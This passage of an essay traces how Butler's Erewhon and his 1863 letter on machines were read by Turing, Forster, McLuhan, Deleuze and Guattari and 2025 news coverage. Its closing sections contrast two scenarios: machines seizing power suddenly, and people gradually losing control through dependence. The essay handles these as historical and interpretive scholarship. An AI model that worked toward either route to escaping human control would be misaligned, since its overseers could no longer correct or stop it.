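The text itself offers evidence that does not depend on Butler's memory or his wish to please anyone. The treatise writer relies on evolution throughout. He argues that consciousness arose from a lifeless earth, and that chance and change over "many millions of years" have moulded the human body. Yet in *The Machines*, when he rejects the promise that machines would be kind masters, he says that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that any of his ancestors had been "another kind of being to myself". These positions conflict, because if his ancestors were always human, he loses his best reason for thinking that conscious machines could come from unconscious ones.

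Many Victorians found it degrading to descend from animals, and Butler gives their complaint to the treatise writer, who has argued like a Darwinian for three chapters. The contradiction is too large to be an accident. The joke is therefore on people whom Darwin had offended, which is another reason to doubt that Darwin was the target. It is also hard to believe that Butler shared the treatise writer's alarm, since this horror is the man's only answer to people who would accept a comfortable servitude.

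The narrator's omissions also fit a parody, though they are weaker evidence. He leaves out reasoning that he finds too obscure to translate. A serious author would have had to supply that reasoning, but Butler could let the narrator cut it and leave an impression of depth. Atmore suggests that the publishers may have insisted on the cuts, but he offers no evidence.

The evidence, then, best supports reading the treatise in the novel as a parody of bad reasoning, although Butler seems to have been curious about life and mechanism from the start. The treatise can still contain true claims, because Butler wanted the argument to be plausible, and a plausible argument usually needs some true premises. One is the treatise writer's point that a population raised on steam cannot safely give it up, which readers can accept without comparing an engine to an animal. He distorts the argument later, when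 he moves from the claim that people need machines to the claim that machines rule them.

In his letter to Darwin, Butler dismissed as absurd the theory that machines would supplant humanity and become a higher kind of life. He did not dismiss the idea that people depend on machines, and he later said something close to it in his own name. In *Life and Habit*, as Allen quotes him, he wrote that "machines are the manner in which man is varying at this moment". He saw this as the way human beings were evolving, so a reader who takes the dependence as a danger needs other evidence for that view.

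## How the text has been quoted, from Turing to the present

Later writers have used Butler's ideas about machines mainly to predict that machines will take control, to describe how far people depend on them, or to argue for giving them up. Few mention the aphid. Most quote the plainer sentences of the 1863 letter, and some misidentify the speaker.

### Turing and machines that take control

The English mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 radio talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the passage. Turing asks his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines are possible. He expects intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thinks this fear is probably mistaken, because intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand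 what the machines were saying. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way mentioned in Butler's novel.

But the novel describes a different way for machines to take control. Turing's machines do so because they think better than people. The treatise writer does imagine machines with a "speech as intricate as our own", but in his account they gain control because people feed them, improve them and come to need them. In another broadcast that year, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This might not work if people depend on machines as heavily as the treatise writer thinks they depend on steam.

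Turing had cited the novel a year earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. The paper's bibliography lists chapters 23 to 25 of *Erewhon* and dates the book to 1865, but it came out in 1872. Butler published an enlarged version of his letter in 1865, which may explain the mistake, but it could equally be a slip.

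Turing's mother, Sara, wrote after his death that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and that it "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". She was well placed to know what he read, but she was only guessing about the book's influence. P. N. Furbank, a close friend whom Turing chose as his literary executor, published a book on Butler in 1948, the year he met Turing.

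Gonçalves finds Butler's influence in places where Turing does not name him. In a 1948 report, Turing compared people's dislike of intelligent machines to their dislike of the idea that another species might supersede them. In the 1950 paper, he compared the role of the experimenter who trains a machine to that of natural selection in evolution, and expected the experimenter to work faster. Butler's Cellarius had said much the same about human selection, but in a footnote to the letter, and the novel leaves that footnote out. Turing certainly knew the novel but may never have seen the footnote, and anyone who compared breeding with evolution could have reached the same thought.

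Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant the 1951 talk. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's work, dismissed its ending as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines, though with "a serious edge". Gonçalves argues that it was satire aimed at intellectuals who thought their reasoning made them superior, and whose power Turing hoped machines would undercut. His best evidence that it was not a passing joke is that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. In the 1950 paper, Turing also called the abilities he expected of machines "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

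This is good evidence that Turing took intelligent machines seriously. It is weaker evidence of how he meant the sentence on *Erewhon*, where he supports a startling prediction by citing a comic novel he had loved since his teens. He probably believed that machines could take control and also enjoyed citing Butler for it. Gonçalves reads the treatise as a satire of Darwin's theory. Butler denied that it was one, but Gonçalves's argument about Turing does not depend on this reading.

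### People who help machines to breed

The writers who use Butler to discuss dependence generally stay closer to the treatise. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground while a worldwide Machine meets all their bodily needs, and their bodies grow weak. The society collapses when the Machine's "mending apparatus" breaks down. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, Taylor and Dorin (2018) note that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. Forster's story combines the two sides of the dispute in Butler's novel. The treatise writer imagined people dying out if all their machines vanished, and the man who answered him feared that human bodies would grow weak.

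Butler's influence on other works is less certain. In Laurence Manning's story "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), robots from another planet laugh at people for believing they are masters of the machines they feed, tend and improve every year. Taylor and Dorin say that this mirrors Butler, but the resemblance does not show that Manning had read him.

In *The Mechanical Bride*, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan (1951) credits *Erewhon* with seeing that machines were becoming like organisms, because they digested fuel and evolved with the help of the people who tended them. Elsewhere in the book, he quotes the treatise writer's remark that a stoker is almost a cook for his engine, and adds that people will soon find it as natural for a factory to make cars unaided as for a liver to secrete bile.

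McLuhan also credits Butler with noticing that people who tend machines take on the machines' "rigidity and thoughtless behaviorism". This seems to be mostly McLuhan's own idea. The treatise writer calls man's soul "a machine-made thing" and says that people think and feel as they do because of machines. But he does not say that tending machines makes people rigid, and he credits machines with making people human.

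McLuhan's best-known version came thirteen years later, in *Understanding Media* (1964). He writes that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world", as the bee is for plants, enabling it to evolve new forms and receiving wealth in return. He repeats the comparison later in the book. He does not name Butler beside the first version, but in another chapter he credits him with the idea that machines have "vicarious powers of reproduction". Butler's influence on the comparison is therefore an inference, though a safe one. McLuhan had little to change, since the treatise writer had already called the bee part of the clover's reproductive system.

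The aphid appears in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They name Butler and borrow his phrase "in another department", which the treatise writer uses for the assembly of a machine's parts, soon after he compares people to the clover's bee. They conclude from this that neither a machine nor a living body is really a single thing. Once both are divided into smaller working parts, they argue, the distinction between them matters much less, and desire is a kind of machinery. In their account, the person who seems to have the desire is left over at the edge of this machinery, as "a parasite of machines".

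In the English translation, Deleuze and Guattari call the human being an "aphidian parasite of machines" or a "machinate mammal". The second phrase comes from the Erewhonian who defends machines, so they present two opposing views as alternative descriptions of human beings. They also turn the treatise writer's question into a statement and drop his alarm. Readers of this passage would not guess that the aphid began as a passing joke in an argument for destroying machines.

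A more recent essay on The Marginalian (2022), a website about books and ideas, applies Butler to software. It describes an algorithm that chooses what people will read, watch or hear, using variables they can neither see nor control, and presents Butler as a prophet "a century and a half ahead of his time". The essay also mentions that the algorithm steers the profits of a company run by people. This complicates the comparison, because the company may be using the algorithm as a limb even while its customers feel ruled by a machine.

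### Refusing the machines

Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, used *Erewhon* against Turing before Turing gave his 1951 talk. In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. He would not rule out sonnets, although he thought that another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better. Gonçalves quotes the letter Trethowan sent to the paper in reply. Trethowan urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and warned that even materialists would have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines".

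Trethowan added the hostility; the treatise writer says that machines "bear no malice" towards people who replace them with better ones. The exchange is another possible reason Turing named *Erewhon* two years later, as he may have been accepting a comparison that a critic had meant as a reproach.

The "Butlerian Jihad" in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), a war in which people destroyed thinking machines long before the story begins, may also be named after Butler. The newsletter Pessimists Archive writes in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* that Butler's letter "is thought to have inspired" the war, but does not say in that sentence who thinks so. The allusion is likely because the name and the event both fit, but without a statement from Herbert it remains an inference. In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians spend years arguing about a mangle, so Herbert's war is closer to the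 letter, in which Cellarius demands the destruction of every machine.

Pessimists Archive also describes the successors in the letter as "hostile creatures". Cellarius says nearly the opposite, since he expects them to be kind.

### The revival of 2025

On 8 January 2025 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared the letter on X and wrote that "the question of pausing or stopping AI is over 161 years old". TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* reproduces his post.

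The arithmetic is right, but a call to destroy every machine is an odd precedent for a pause. The treatise writer in *Erewhon* comes closer to Wildeford's question, because he wants an "immediate stop to all further mechanical progress" and would keep the older machines. Neither proposal is limited to thinking machines, so the connection with AI depends on the general claim that people should stop machines before they become too powerful to stop.

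News sites linked Butler to AI more directly. TechSpot wrote in its headline that "one man warned us about AI", and suggested in the article that the letter may be the first published argument for halting technological progress to keep machines from dominating people. IFLScience's headline said that Butler "predicted" AI would rise and rule over humanity. The article calls *Erewhon* a satirical novel, but someone who reads only the headline would think Butler was making a serious forecast, although he told Darwin that the theory about machines was absurd.

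The next example came from a website about the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence outruns human control. Danaylov (2025), in *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*, credits Butler with a vision of machines that would one day "replace humanity". He quotes the lines about "creating our own successors" and about people becoming "the inferior race". But Cellarius was asking who would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", a question about rank, and in the next paragraph he says that man will continue to exist, "nay even to improve". The artist Joost Rekveld, who reprints Butler's letter on his website, also questions the premise. He doubts that people rule the earth now, and if they don't, machines could not inherit that position from them.

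TechSpot quoted the sentence "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them". People prefer lines like this to the aphid because they make sense on their own and sound like warnings. The aphid needs the parasites and ant-heap that come before it, and even then it is unclear who serves whom. The website of the arts group FoAM does include the aphid, on a page of extracts from *The Book of the Machines* that has the phrase as its file name. The page correctly credits the passage to *Erewhon* and 1872.

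### Lost speakers and wrong dates

An extract posted to an internet forum in 2011 shows how a cut can change the meaning. It joins three passages from chapter 25 of the novel. In the first, the treatise writer points to the steam engine's self-regulating parts and warns of the "doom" man is preparing for himself. In the second, he says people must either suffer now or see their own creatures gradually supersede them. The third begins, "There is reason to hope that the machines will use us kindly".

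In the novel, the treatise writer follows the second passage with "Herein lies our danger". He complains that many people "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future", and introduces their reasons, including the hope of kind treatment, with "They say". The extract replaces all this with three dots and stops before he rejects the argument.

The result is a single speaker who announces a catastrophe, then consoles himself that the new masters will be kind. A reader could take this as resignation or a dark joke.

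The person who posted the extract credited it to "Darwin among the Machines", which makes the mistake harder to catch. A reader who looked up the letter would find a very similar sentence, that "the machines will treat us kindly", which Cellarius offers as his own view. The extract would then seem roughly accurate, even though its wording comes from a book in which the writer rejects that hope.

Many people know the letter only at second hand. The blogger behind Rough Type knew it for years mainly through quotations in George Dyson's *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), then reprinted it on the blog with the date 1865. Dyson's book is about the evolution of global intelligence, and he acknowledged his debt to Butler in the title.

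A history website at Dickinson College cites three pages of Dyson for its entry on the letter, Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The entry misstates the letter's title as "Darwin Amongst the Machines", gives Butler's age as 28 instead of 27, and presents a paraphrase, that machines are "gaining ground on us every day", as a quotation. These errors are small and may not be Dyson's. Osborne's claim that "Darwin was offended" matters more, and it is hard to reconcile with Butler's visit to Darwin's home soon after the novel came out.

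### Revolt or dependence

People who worry about AI takeover may mean a sudden seizure of power, in which a system turns on the people who run it, or a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one task after another until they can no longer take them back. The treatise fits the gradual version much better, because its machines never plot or revolt. The only rebels are human, and its writer calls the destruction he proposes "our rebellion against their infant power".

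Butler never describes a machine carrying out a plan, though some of his language suggests a plot, as when he says machines have "betrayed" man into helping them.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, is a better model for a sudden takeover. Taylor and Dorin see some of Butler's ideas about reproduction in it, because the robots do most of the work of making more robots. The robots come to despise their human masters and surround the factory. The people inside can bargain only with the secret formula for the living material, without which the robots will die out.

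In Butler's 1863 letter, Cellarius similarly argues that people will be safe because machines need them. He imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man has died and that all foreign trade has stopped. He says the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be as badly off without people, or worse. He also promises that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he admits that machines may develop reproductive organs, because "man's interest lies in that direction".

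If people profit from machines that can build other machines, they have a reason to end the machines' dependence on humans, which was supposed to keep humans safe. The robots in Čapek's play have to fight for the formula, but in Butler's letter people could give machines this ability themselves, one improvement at a time.
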